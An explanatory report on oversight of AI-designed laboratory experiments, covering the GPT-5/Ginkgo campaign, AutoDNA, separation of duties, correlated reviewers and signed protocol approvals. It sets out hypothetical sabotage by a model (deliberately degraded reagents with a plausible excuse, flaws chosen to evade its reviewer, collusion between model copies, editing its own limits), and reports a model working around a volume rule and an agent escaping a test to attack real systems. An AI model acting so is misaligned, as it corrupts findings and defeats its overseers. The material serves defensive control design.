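# Protocol Review, Separation of Duties and Human Sign-Off for AI-Designed Experiments

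## How an AI-designed experiment is run, and how it can go wrong

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results inform the next choice. The idea is older than today's language models. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, the template came from Adam, a "robot scientist" whose makers described its design in 2004 and its discoveries in 2009. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with its own equipment, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Language models have broadened what these laboratories attempt. The full goal, as *AutoLabs* describes it for chemistry, is to automate reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, running it with robots, monitoring it and interpreting the results.

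A protocol is the full set of instructions for an experiment, covering materials, amounts, steps, settings, controls and planned analysis. The designer writes the protocol, the executor runs it, and the analyst turns the data into a finding. A person, a model or ordinary software can fill any of these roles, and in a self-driving laboratory one model may fill more than one.

Protocol review, separation of duties and human sign-off are controls on that arrangement. A reviewer examines a protocol and reports problems but has no authority to release it. An approver can release it and is accountable for doing so. A sign-off is the approver's recorded decision on one exact version of the protocol. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can complete or corrupt it alone. Following one real series of experiments is the easiest way to see where these controls could be placed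 and what they would have to catch.

### The OpenAI and Ginkgo study

In February 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds automated laboratories, reported a campaign to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal under a single set of limits. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. It uses lysate, a liquid extract containing the protein-making machinery of bacteria, mixed with DNA that encodes the wanted protein and with salts, sugars, amino acids and energy sources. The test protein glows green, so a light reading shows how much of it a mixture has made.

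In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-5 design the experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells. Each design used 312 wells to test 78 recipes four times each, and the rest held controls and known amounts of the protein for calibration. GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier data for the first round. A validation schema, a set of machine-checked rules on layout, volumes and stock, rejected designs that the laboratory could not run. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

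A recipe must be translated into machine instructions before a robot can carry it out, and this is an obstacle in many laboratories. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) presents an AI system built for this step alone, because setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is slow. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 produced a structured file listing what should go into each well, and custom code turned the file into runs on Catalyst, Ginkgo's control software. Ginkgo staff had written all the Catalyst protocols, so GPT-5 could vary the ingredients but not the movements of the machines.

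The robots then built each reaction in steps. One dispenser put down a base buffer, another added tiny droplets of the variable ingredients, and a liquid handler added the DNA. The lysate went in last, bringing each well to 20 microlitres. The plates were usually incubated at 30 °C for 20 hours, but sometimes for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Some sets were instead incubated for six hours with shaking.

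A plate reader measured the glow, and software converted it into grams of protein per litre. In the early rounds, the team gave GPT-5 only a file of those yields. From the fourth round on, the team also sent raw readings, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. An analyst who has only the yields cannot tell a plate that sat for 20 hours from one that sat for 30, and so cannot correct for the difference.

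GPT-5 used the data to write laboratory notebook entries describing trends, odd results and new hypotheses, and then designed the next batch. This took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. In early entries, GPT-5 criticised the scatter between copies of the same recipe, where the standard deviation exceeded 40% of the mean. In response, Ginkgo staff reformulated several stock solutions, and the median scatter per plate fell to 17%. In other entries, GPT-5 proposed ingredients that were not on the list. There were so many that the team asked it to rank them, then bought the ones that were for sale.

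The campaign ran for six rounds over six months, and the last three rounds took only two months. Smith and colleagues number the rounds from zero.

| Round | Plates | Unique recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only its training to draw on |
| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Data from Step 0 |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, analysis tools, the leading rival paper, fuller data; better DNA template and lysate |
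| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Human experts' rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

The figures for the experiment's scale conflict. The paper's results section gives 480 plates and 29,527 unique recipes, but its discussion section gives over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes. The plates listed round by round add up to 480, so that figure is better supported. The recipes listed round by round add up to 28,008, which matches neither total.

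The best recipe made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, from Olsen and colleagues (2025). Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields, which for the Olsen recipe is $1,676 divided by 2.4. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre, about 27% more, so its mixture cost works out to around $1,280 per litre. Roughly half of the saving therefore came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

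It is harder to say how much of this is due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up over 90% of the cost of the Olsen recipe, and Ginkgo's standard set-up dispensed both in fixed amounts that were lower than Olsen's, so some of the saving seems to come from the set-up rather than the model's choices. The jump in performance at Step 3 came when the team changed the tools, the data, the DNA template and the lysate all at once. The $698 was calculated from Olsen's published figures rather than measured in a side-by-side run. Every author was a current or former employee of the two companies, which paid for the work. OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one synthesis system. None of this makes the saving doubtful, but "the AI cut the cost by 40%" is less precise than it looks.

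Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables, and did the manual experiments. Six more monitored the laboratory remotely. Staff made the lysate, redesigned the DNA template, tested stock solutions for precipitation and re-ran the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, which produced the $422 figure. GPT-5 designed the experiments and did most of the analysis. Robots, software and staff carried out the experiments together, and the staff could also notice when something looked wrong.

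### AutoDNA, where several agents share the work

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that divides the work among six agents, each a language model with its own role. A planning agent drafts a procedure with help from an agent that searches the literature. The planning agent then consults a third agent, which tracks reagents, and drops any procedure whose reagents are not in stock. A programming agent writes the code for the instruments. An execution agent schedules and runs the code, validates the results and reports back. If the result falls short, a hypothesis agent suggests what to change and the planning agent starts again.

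The agents catch some errors. In a test for genetic sequences, the programming agent found that its code left out a reagent transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

In its largest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 short DNA strands and read it back correctly. According to the July 2025 preprint, this write-and-read cycle took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports 11,382 instrument operations for the version that *Nature* published on 4 November 2026.

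*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that the demonstrations covered only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked the reagents, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Whether this was enough human oversight is disputed. AutoDNA divides the work among its six agents by skill, so they do not provide six independent checks. All of them serve the same request, and the agent that runs an experiment also validates it.

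### Mistakes, misuse and sabotage

A loop of this kind can go wrong through a mistake, misuse by the person who requests the experiment, or sabotage by the model. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), an early classification, sorted the risks of AI agents in science by the user's intent: direct malice, indirect malice, or no intended harm but unintended consequences. These categories cover misuse and mistakes. Sabotage, the deliberate corruption of an experiment or its results, needs a separate category because the model may commit it even when the user's intentions are good.

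Whatever the source, the damage is either physical harm to people, equipment or surroundings, or a false finding, meaning a wrong result that somebody believes. These call for different precautions, because a person can stop a dangerous step only before it runs, while a false finding does its damage later, which leaves time to check it. A self-driving laboratory leaves less time, because each round's finding shapes the next round's design. The Ginkgo reactions were tiny and the most likely physical loss was a wasted plate, so false findings were the main danger there. Physical harm would be a much greater concern in a laboratory that handles pathogens or reactive chemicals.

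An AI-designed experiment can produce a false finding by mistake, even when every instruction is valid. Suppose a model designs a plate and puts all the control reactions in the outermost column, where liquid evaporates fastest. The controls do badly, so forty new recipes look better than they are.

The actual mistakes in the Ginkgo study were cruder. In one plate design, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of base buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the total came out above 20 microlitres. Scientific American describes what seems to be the same episode, in which the design called for a negative amount of water and the technicians saw the problem but ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. In another design, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand, so every well received only glucose and ribose from the recipe. Two flawed plates out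 of 480 is a rate of 0.4%, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the system worked remarkably well. The rate is better read as a minimum, because it counts only the flaws that somebody found after the run, and a plate that makes no protein is hard to miss. An error that changed yields by a tenth could easily have gone unnoticed, since the median scatter between copies of the same recipe was 17%.

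An experiment can go wrong in its design or in how it is carried out. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions as ways a biological experiment can depart from a sound plan. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, focuses more on the model, arguing that language models can write fluent instructions without the sense of materials and physical limits that researchers get from training and experience.

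Analysis can fail too, even when the robots have done their work. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials around the clock, and a 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that it had made dozens of new ones within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

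A check for errors will not catch deliberate misuse. Suppose a customer of a remote laboratory orders what the form calls a routine test of a cleaning product, but really wants to learn how to injure people. The design is competent and the robots follow it exactly, so there is no error to find. For this reason, Turner separates operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which may catch a measurement scheduled before the sample is in place, but screening for misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work.

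The worry grows as more people gain access to automated laboratories. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run. In an NPR report by Riddle (2026), the bioengineer Drew Endy says that biology has so far had some natural protection because it is hard to master. Automated laboratories supply some of that mastery, though how much is unknown. Turner adds that the AutoDNA paper does not establish that novices could do dangerous work with it.

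**Sabotage.** Suppose a company has a model test an additive it hopes to sell. The model assigns the additive's samples to a batch of reagent that its own records show to be degraded, and enters a plausible reason in the notebook. The additive appears not to work, and the company drops it. In the lab, this looks the same as bad luck or careless design. Even the overfilled Ginkgo plate could have been an arithmetic mistake or a model working around a rule that blocked its target, and the wells alone would not show which.

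*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that present models "do not appear to sabotage on their own", though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. But models have taken unauthorised actions. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. In a separate cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Neither incident was sabotage in the sense used here. According to The Decoder, AISI believes the agent was pursuing its assigned task and that the deception was a by-product. An agent that uses robots to pursue a yield target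 could presumably overstep its limits in the same way.

As of November 2026, there appears to be no documented public case of an AI system sabotaging a physical experiment. This is only mildly reassuring, because much of what outsiders know about misbehaving agents comes from the developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A laboratory might also have mistaken a successful sabotage for an ordinary failed experiment.

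## Dividing the work so that no one party controls the result

Sabotage is easiest to pass off as an ordinary failed experiment when the saboteur also explains the failure. Honest mistakes go unnoticed for a similar reason, since whoever made the mistake tends to interpret the results with the same wrong belief. Banks and computer scientists were separating duties to deal with this problem long before laboratories faced it.

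### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people or programs can keep the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that this mattered for computers, and they give the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The principle covers accidents as well as deception, which is useful in a laboratory where nobody can easily tell the two apart.

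David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business records in 1987. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, explains that Clark and Wilson's model has two main parts. The "well-formed transaction" keeps the records inside a computer consistent with one another. Separation of duty helps ensure that the records match the world, which the computer cannot check directly. Clark and Wilson give the example of a company buying goods, where someone must place the order, record the invoice, check that the goods arrived and authorise payment. One person doing all four jobs could pay for goods that never existed, and every record would agree. If different people do them, a fraud needs at least one accomplice.

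Laboratory data have the same weakness. A data file can be complete and consistent even though the wells held the wrong liquid. Sensors reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A dispenser's log may show that five microlitres came from bottle 12, but not that bottle 12 contained the liquid named on its label.

In banking, the everyday version of separation of duties is the maker-checker rule, under which one employee enters a transaction and another must confirm it. The more general principle, given in guidance on the Reserve Bank of India's website, is that banks should segregate duties and not give staff conflicting responsibilities.

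### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars a party who holds one role from ever holding the other. Dynamic separation lets a party hold both roles but not use both on the same task.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, illustrate the difference with an invoice. A clerk enters it, a purchasing officer verifies it, and a supervisor authorises payment. A static rule would stop the officer from ever entering an invoice, even when there is a backlog and the officer is free. Real offices let officers enter invoices but never verify the ones they entered. Nash and Poland warn that if a rule halts work whenever one authorised person is at lunch, staff will work around it, for example by borrowing passwords. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, go further and call static separation impractical because human organisations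 do not work that way.

A dynamic rule can be enforced only if the system tracks who did each step. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) proposes keeping that history on the record itself, just as a paper form carries its own signatures. In Sandhu's example, a voucher for a cheque starts as a list of steps and roles: a clerk prepares it, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles, and the software refuses anyone whose name is already there. A clerk who prepared the voucher therefore cannot issue that cheque, but can issue others.

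Static separation needs no such memory. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a policy with threshold k is satisfied if no group of k − 1 users together holds all the permissions a task requires, so at least k people would have to work together to complete it. Setting k = 2 prevents one person from completing the task alone, and k = 3 also rules out any pair. Checking such a policy can become intractable in general, but it is easy when k is small, as it would be in a laboratory.

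Static and dynamic rules both have loopholes that matter for AI models. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses permission to place orders, and then receives permission to authorise payments, so he can authorise payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once, so he never broke the static rule. Li and colleagues also criticise the dynamic rule in the American ANSI/NIST standard for role-based access, which only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Bob could log out, log back in under the other role and pay for his order. A language model is in the same position when someone has it design an experiment in one conversation and analyse the data in a new one.

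Static separation, where roles are fixed, seems better for models, and dynamic separation, where roles can change between campaigns, seems better for people. Flexibility is useful because of lunch breaks, backlogs and scarce staff, which matter much less for software. A laboratory can often keep one model permanently as designer and a different one as analyst. Scientists are harder to find, and a scientist who designed one campaign can reasonably approve somebody else's.

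A dynamic rule also depends on what counts as "the same task". Sandhu distinguishes a voucher, which is finished after a few steps, from an account, which may receive hundreds of entries. He says that requiring a different person for every entry in the account would paralyse the organisation. The protocol for one plate resembles the voucher, and the campaign resembles the account. But in a self-driving laboratory, each protocol depends on the last result. Suppose two models swap design and analysis after every round. Neither analyses its own design, but each bases its next design on its own latest analysis, and could slant that analysis to justify the design it wants. It is safer to fix the models' roles for the whole campaign.

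### The duties in a laboratory

A campaign involves eight duties: setting the goal, designing the protocol, reviewing it, approving it, executing it, holding the raw data, analysing the data, and changing the limits. The limits include the permitted materials, volumes and temperatures, and the list of who holds each role. The table below applies the reasoning about cheques and invoices to these duties. The table is not an established laboratory standard.

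| Duties to keep apart | What one party could do with both |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and approve | Request harmful or reckless work and release it with nobody else's agreement |
| Design and review | Pass its own mistakes, which looked right the first time too |
| Design and approve | Release a protocol that no other party has accepted |
| Design and execute | Change the steps at the machine after approval, to suit its own purpose |
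| Design and analyse | Blame a flaw in the design on chance or on the material under test |
| Approve and execute | Run an unapproved version and approve it afterwards |
| Execute and hold the raw data | Erase the traces of a botched or altered run |
| Execute and analyse | Report a bad run as a good one, or a good one as bad |
| Hold the raw data and analyse | Remove or alter readings that contradict the finding |
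| Change the limits and design, approve or execute | Move a limit that stands in the way, then carry on as if within bounds |

Four parties are enough to meet every requirement in the table. One could set the goal and design the experiment, another review and execute it, a third approve it and analyse the results, and a fourth hold the raw data and control the limits. Three are too few because a different party must handle each of design, approval, execution and control of the limits.

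Some combinations of roles are tolerable. A scientist who sets the goal will often want to design the experiment too, which is acceptable if somebody else approves it. A party that both reviews and approves an experiment designed by someone else is not approving its own design, but the laboratory then has only one check, although it appears to have two.

The comparison with banking has a limit. A cheque needs every signature, so one refusal stops it, and one refusal can also stop a dangerous experiment if the equipment will not start without the required approvals. But an executor can corrupt a result by swapping two reagents without anyone's agreement, and the false finding will stand unless somebody notices. Separation helps here only if the other parties check the work and have enough information to detect the problem.

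Neither of the systems described earlier fully separates these duties. In the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5 designed the experiments and did most of the analysis, although the staff controlled the machine protocols and did re-runs by hand, which limited the damage this overlap could do. AutoDNA combines execution with validation.

### One model in two roles

Having the same party design the experiment and analyze the results is the combination most likely to hide an honest error, even though the designer knows best what the experiment was for. In the earlier example, all the plate's controls were in the outermost column. A model that overlooked evaporation when it laid out the plate will probably overlook it again when it analyzes the data, and the next round will then build on forty false improvements.

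A model that meant to deceive could deliberately exploit the same position. In the earlier example of the additive tested with degraded reagent, the model could leave the batch number out of its analysis without falsifying any readings. A separate analyst with the batch records could compare results across batches and might find the cause, but only if the experiment included enough batches.

Running two instances of the same model, one as designer and one as analyst, may not separate their duties, even if each has its own account, permissions and log. In computer security, each account is a "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the unit of accountability. But Simon and Zurko point out that one user may have several principals, and that duties must be divided between users. An employee with two logins, for example, still counts as one user. Two instances of one model are a less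 clear case, because they don't share a memory and may have different purposes, but they share whatever the model learned in training.

In 1990, Sandhu considered how to separate duties once programs took over the decisions of clerks and supervisors. He wanted three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque. He also wanted the separation to apply to the people who wrote, maintained and installed them, so that no one programmer could modify all three. He disagreed with people who argued that a single program could do all three jobs, provided that its programmer did not operate it. For an AI model, the equivalent of the programmer is whoever trains it, writes its instructions and installs its updates. If one developer's model fills every role, one faulty update can affect them all.

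A second instance of the same model has the same blind spots as the first, but it can still be useful. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so a fresh instance may catch an arithmetic mistake that the first one made. It also starts without the first instance's long chain of reasoning or any misleading text that the first one picked up.

### When two checkers miss the same problem

The value of a second checker depends on how often it misses the same problems as the first. Let p be the share of problems that each checker misses and r the correlation between their misses. When r = 0, a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely, and when r = 1, they miss exactly the same problems.

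To find how often both fail, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both score 1 is the average of the two scores multiplied together. That average equals p × p plus the covariance of the scores, which is r times their variance. The variance of a score that is always 0 or 1 is p(1 − p). So:

Share missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of problems, the results are as follows.

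| Correlation r | Problems that both miss | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, adding the second checker cuts the number of missed problems by a factor of ten. If the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, the second checker cuts the number by less than half. A laboratory that multiplies 10% by 10% and reports a 1% failure rate is assuming that r is zero, and it can verify this only by testing both checkers on the same known errors.

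A small shared blind spot can push r towards 0.5. Suppose that 5% of problems are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because the protocol leaves out the information that would reveal them, and that each checker independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10% of all problems, and both miss about 5.3%, so r = 0.47. Adding a third checker with the same blind spot would only reduce the share missed by every checker to 5.0%.

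On 11 August 2020, Citibank was supposed to pay lenders about $7.8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them about $894 million of principal that it had meant to keep. According to BTW Media, a maker, a checker and an approver all wrongly assumed that selecting one field on the screen would direct the principal to an internal account, when the operating instructions required three. The final warning didn't show the total amount or say that principal would leave the bank. *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, a memo by the law firm Cadwalader, adds that the software sent every payment outside the bank unless someone overrode the default. A fourth person with the same screen and the same assumption would probably have approved the payment too, but someone who saw only the total about to leave the bank might well have stopped it.

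Several things can raise r in a laboratory:

- **Shared training.** Models that learned from the same material are likely to have learned some of the same errors, and copies of one model have all their training in common.
- **Shared prompts.** Two reviewers with the same instructions will look for the same faults and tend to neglect the same others.
- **Shared data.** If the reagent database is wrong, every reviewer who relies on it may pass the same bad protocol.
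- **Sight of the other verdict.** A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already passed a protocol may look less hard.
- **A common manager.** Pressure to finish the campaign reaches both reviewers at once.

The remedies are to use different models, give them different instructions, keep their records separately, and hide each verdict until both are in. Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of "least common mechanism" is to minimise the machinery that all users depend on, so that a mistake in it harms fewer of them.

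A weaker second checker can be more useful than a stronger one if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of problems. Adding an equally good checker whose misses correlate with the first's at r = 0.5 leaves 5.5% of problems undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, but independently of the first, leaves only 3%. This is a reason to use an older or simpler model from another developer, or ordinary software with fixed rules, even where a copy of the best model would score higher by itself.

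The formula is a much better guide to accidents than to sabotage, because the 10% is an average over many kinds of problem and a saboteur does not choose among them at random. A model that intends sabotage and can predict what its reviewer overlooks will choose a flaw that the reviewer may have a close to 100% chance of missing. The model can presumably predict a copy of itself more easily than any other reviewer.

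### Collusion and the administrator

Separation of duties means that fraud requires collusion, but it does not prevent collusion. Simon and Zurko explain that a fraud needing two people is riskier because it is more likely to come to light than a fraud needing only one. That risk deters people who fear being caught, but it is unclear how well it would deter a model. Two copies of a model might not even need to agree on anything, because their shared training could lead both to respond to a situation in the same way.

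Clark and Wilson suggested guarding against collusion by choosing at random who performs each step, so that would-be conspirators could not count on working together. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, the RGL250, that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It recognised up to twelve authorising officers, divided into two teams. Each day a manager activated one or two officers from each team, and every instruction needed approval from both teams. A laboratory could do something similar by drawing each reviewer from a pool of models by different developers, though few models may be suitable.

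The administrator who assigns the roles can undo this division of work. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. The RGL250 had a gap of this kind, since its managers could also be authorising officers. A manager could therefore help decide who would approve payments each day and also be one of the approvers.

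The simplest protection is to give the administrator no other duty in the campaign and to require a second person's agreement for any change of role. A role change in the middle of a campaign needs extra care because it can create Bob's loophole. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling the unfinished tasks that involve the old permission, or keeping a history of who did what on each one. A log of role changes also helps, but only if the administrator cannot edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder caution that a clever attacker can undo the tampering and erase the record of it.

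In an automated laboratory, the administrator may be a model. A model that writes code for the instruments may also be able to edit the file that lists roles and limits, perhaps because somebody gave it broad access to save time. It could then change the limits, whatever its official role. Laboratories should ask the O'Hara question about every model they connect, and repeat it at each higher level of access.

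## Fixing the approved protocol and controlling changes to it

A model that can edit the file of limits can probably also edit a protocol after someone has approved it, and it could do so without any bad intent. Suppose an approver signs off a plate of reactions. That evening, the designer replaces a reagent that has run short and saves the file under the same name. The robot runs the edited file in the morning, but the signature on record is for the original version.

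An approval applies to the version that the approver read, so it means little unless the laboratory can show that the equipment ran that version. Showing this takes five steps: writing the protocol in machine-readable form, checking it against fixed rules, tying the sign-off to one exact version, having the executor reject any other version, and sending each later change back to the approver as a list of differences. The systems described below do the first two quite thoroughly and the other three only in part.

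### Rules that software can check

A protocol in ordinary prose leaves gaps for the executor to fill. "Incubate overnight" could mean 12 hours or 20. A machine-readable protocol has a named field for each choice, with a number and a unit, so software can check each value against a rule. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, unlike the self-checks in AutoLabs, which rely on a model's judgement.

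In the OpenAI and Ginkgo study, Smith and colleagues wrote their rules with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. One set covered the plate's format, the columns reserved for calibration, and the number and position of the controls. Another checked that each recipe had the right number of copies, and a third checked that every ingredient was in stock and that its volume was permitted.

A gap in these rules allowed the overfilled plate. GPT-5 was meant to vary only 11 of the 20 microlitres in each well, with buffer, DNA solution and lysate taking up the rest, but the software did not stop it from changing the buffer volume. The team then added a check to prevent this. Rules added one failure at a time are likely to be weakest at the start of a new kind of experiment.

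Operating limits can also take a mathematical form. In *Safe-SDL*, x stands for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks. Each limit is a function of x that is zero or negative when the state is acceptable. A ceiling of 80 °C, for example, becomes c(x) = T − 80. The permitted region is the set of states that satisfy every limit at once:

C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i }

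Before any hardware moves, the software logs the request, locks the equipment involved, simulates the change and checks the simulation against the limits. It runs the step only if the simulation passes, then uses sensors to confirm the result. The simulation covers the whole path from the current state to the target, because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, the simulation predicts that adding a catalyst all at once would cause a dangerous rise in temperature. The software rejects the command, and the planning model proposes adding the catalyst over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* is a framework paper, so the example is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how often the method works.

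Google researchers have built a simulation check of this kind, called VERID. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes a live software model of everything on a robot's deck. Each block of commands must run successfully on a copy of that model before it reaches the robot. In one test, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips needed at least 72.0 mm, but the trough was only 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the command. The agent then changed its plan to mix with seven tips and take samples in two passes of four.

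Other rules apply to each device's driver, the software that turns a command such as "dispense" into the machine's actions. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can use only the commands in drivers that engineers have reviewed. The software checks that each command exists and that its inputs are complete, of the right type and within the permitted range. An agent may help to improve a driver, but nobody should rewrite one while an experiment is running. A new version has to pass review, and the device's software has to restart, before agents can use it.

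Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is testing a shared specification for drivers called the Model Hardware Standard. Each driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Users supply some of the information about the device by writing it in plain language or answering an agent's questions. If a user gives the wrong weight for a robot arm, the file may be wrong too. A person should check any limits that an agent helped to write, since that agent may later have to work within them.

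### What the rules cannot judge

A protocol can pass every check and still make no sense. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested an agent that writes protocols for EOS, a laboratory control system. EOS checks that the devices exist, that no steps depend on each other in a circle, and that the settings have valid ranges and units. The agent made 35 attempts at a colour-mixing task in a simulated laboratory and got 33 right first time. In one of the two failures, the protocol mixed the colours without fetching a beaker, though each step was presumably valid on its own.

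A physically possible protocol can also give wrong results. In another VERID test, an agent wrote an 11-step dilution that should have halved the dye concentration at each step. The agent left the pipette tips at their default height, on the floor of the well, where dense dye collected. The tips carried forward about 70% of the dye instead of 50%. The simulator, which tracks volumes and positions, did not predict this. The agent noticed the odd results and suspected poor mixing, but a human operator found the cause by watching the video. With the tips 1.5 mm higher and a different mixing pattern, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99, close to the intended 2.

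Rules are even less useful against dishonesty. In the earlier sabotage example, a model tested an additive with a degraded batch of reagent. The batch was in stock, the volumes were normal and the controls were in place. A rule could ban batches past a certain age, but no field in the protocol would show that the model chose this batch to make the additive fail.

Some dangers, such as excessive heat or a banned material, are easy to write rules for, but dangerous combinations of materials are harder. Fifty permitted materials make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three, and a laboratory is unlikely to have considered them all. The purpose of the work is harder still to check, because an order for a "routine test of a cleaning product" would look the same whatever the customer intended. Ren and colleagues state that PUDA does not certify chemical safety or choose the scientific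 objective, and they leave those jobs to other safeguards, including laboratory procedures and human approval. An approver who sees that a protocol has passed its automatic checks therefore still knows little about whether its materials are safe together or what the work is for.

### Tying the approval to one version

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to make a second file that matches the fingerprint of the first. A laboratory could use this to enforce an approval as follows:

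1. Software puts the protocol into a standard layout, so that a stray space does not change the fingerprint.
2. The approver reads the protocol, and the software computes its fingerprint.
3. The approver signs the fingerprint with a private digital key. The signed record also gives the time and what the approval allows, such as one run before Friday.
4. Just before starting, the executor computes the fingerprint of the file it is about to run and compares it with the signed one.
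5. If the two differ, or the approval has expired, the executor refuses to run the file.

The signature matters because a designer who can alter the protocol can also compute a new fingerprint, but cannot sign it without the approver's key. The designer and any model that administers the system must not have access to that key. The limit on runs stops anyone from reusing an old approval to repeat an experiment that was meant to happen once.

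The fingerprint must also cover everything the protocol relies on. If a protocol has the instrument run "method 7" and somebody edits method 7, the protocol file does not change. At Ginkgo, approving GPT-5's file alone would not have protected against a later change to the code that translated it for the machines. Labs can solve this by including the fingerprints of the methods, drivers and translation code, or by approving the final machine instructions.

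The approver also has to see the same protocol that the executor will run. A diagram is easier to read than a long file of settings, but the two can end up different. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this in EOS by generating the diagram and the protocol text from the same stored data, so a change to one appears in the other.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a controller that replaces a dangerous command from the model with the closest safe one during the run. This is sensible, but the equipment then does something that nobody approved in detail. The controller should record each replacement as a deviation, so that the analyst knows, for example, that a reaction ran cooler than planned.

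Fingerprinting a complete protocol works well for a plate of fixed recipes, but not for an agent that chooses each measurement after seeing the last result, because there is no complete protocol to sign in advance. The approver can instead sign a set of limits, and the executor can check each request against them. This approval is much broader, since it covers every experiment within the limits, including ones the approver never thought of.

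Some adaptive work can later be turned into a fixed procedure. Anthropic reports that Claude learned to align a laser by making adjustments and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that repeats the alignment without further reasoning. A laboratory could review and fingerprint such a script in the usual way.

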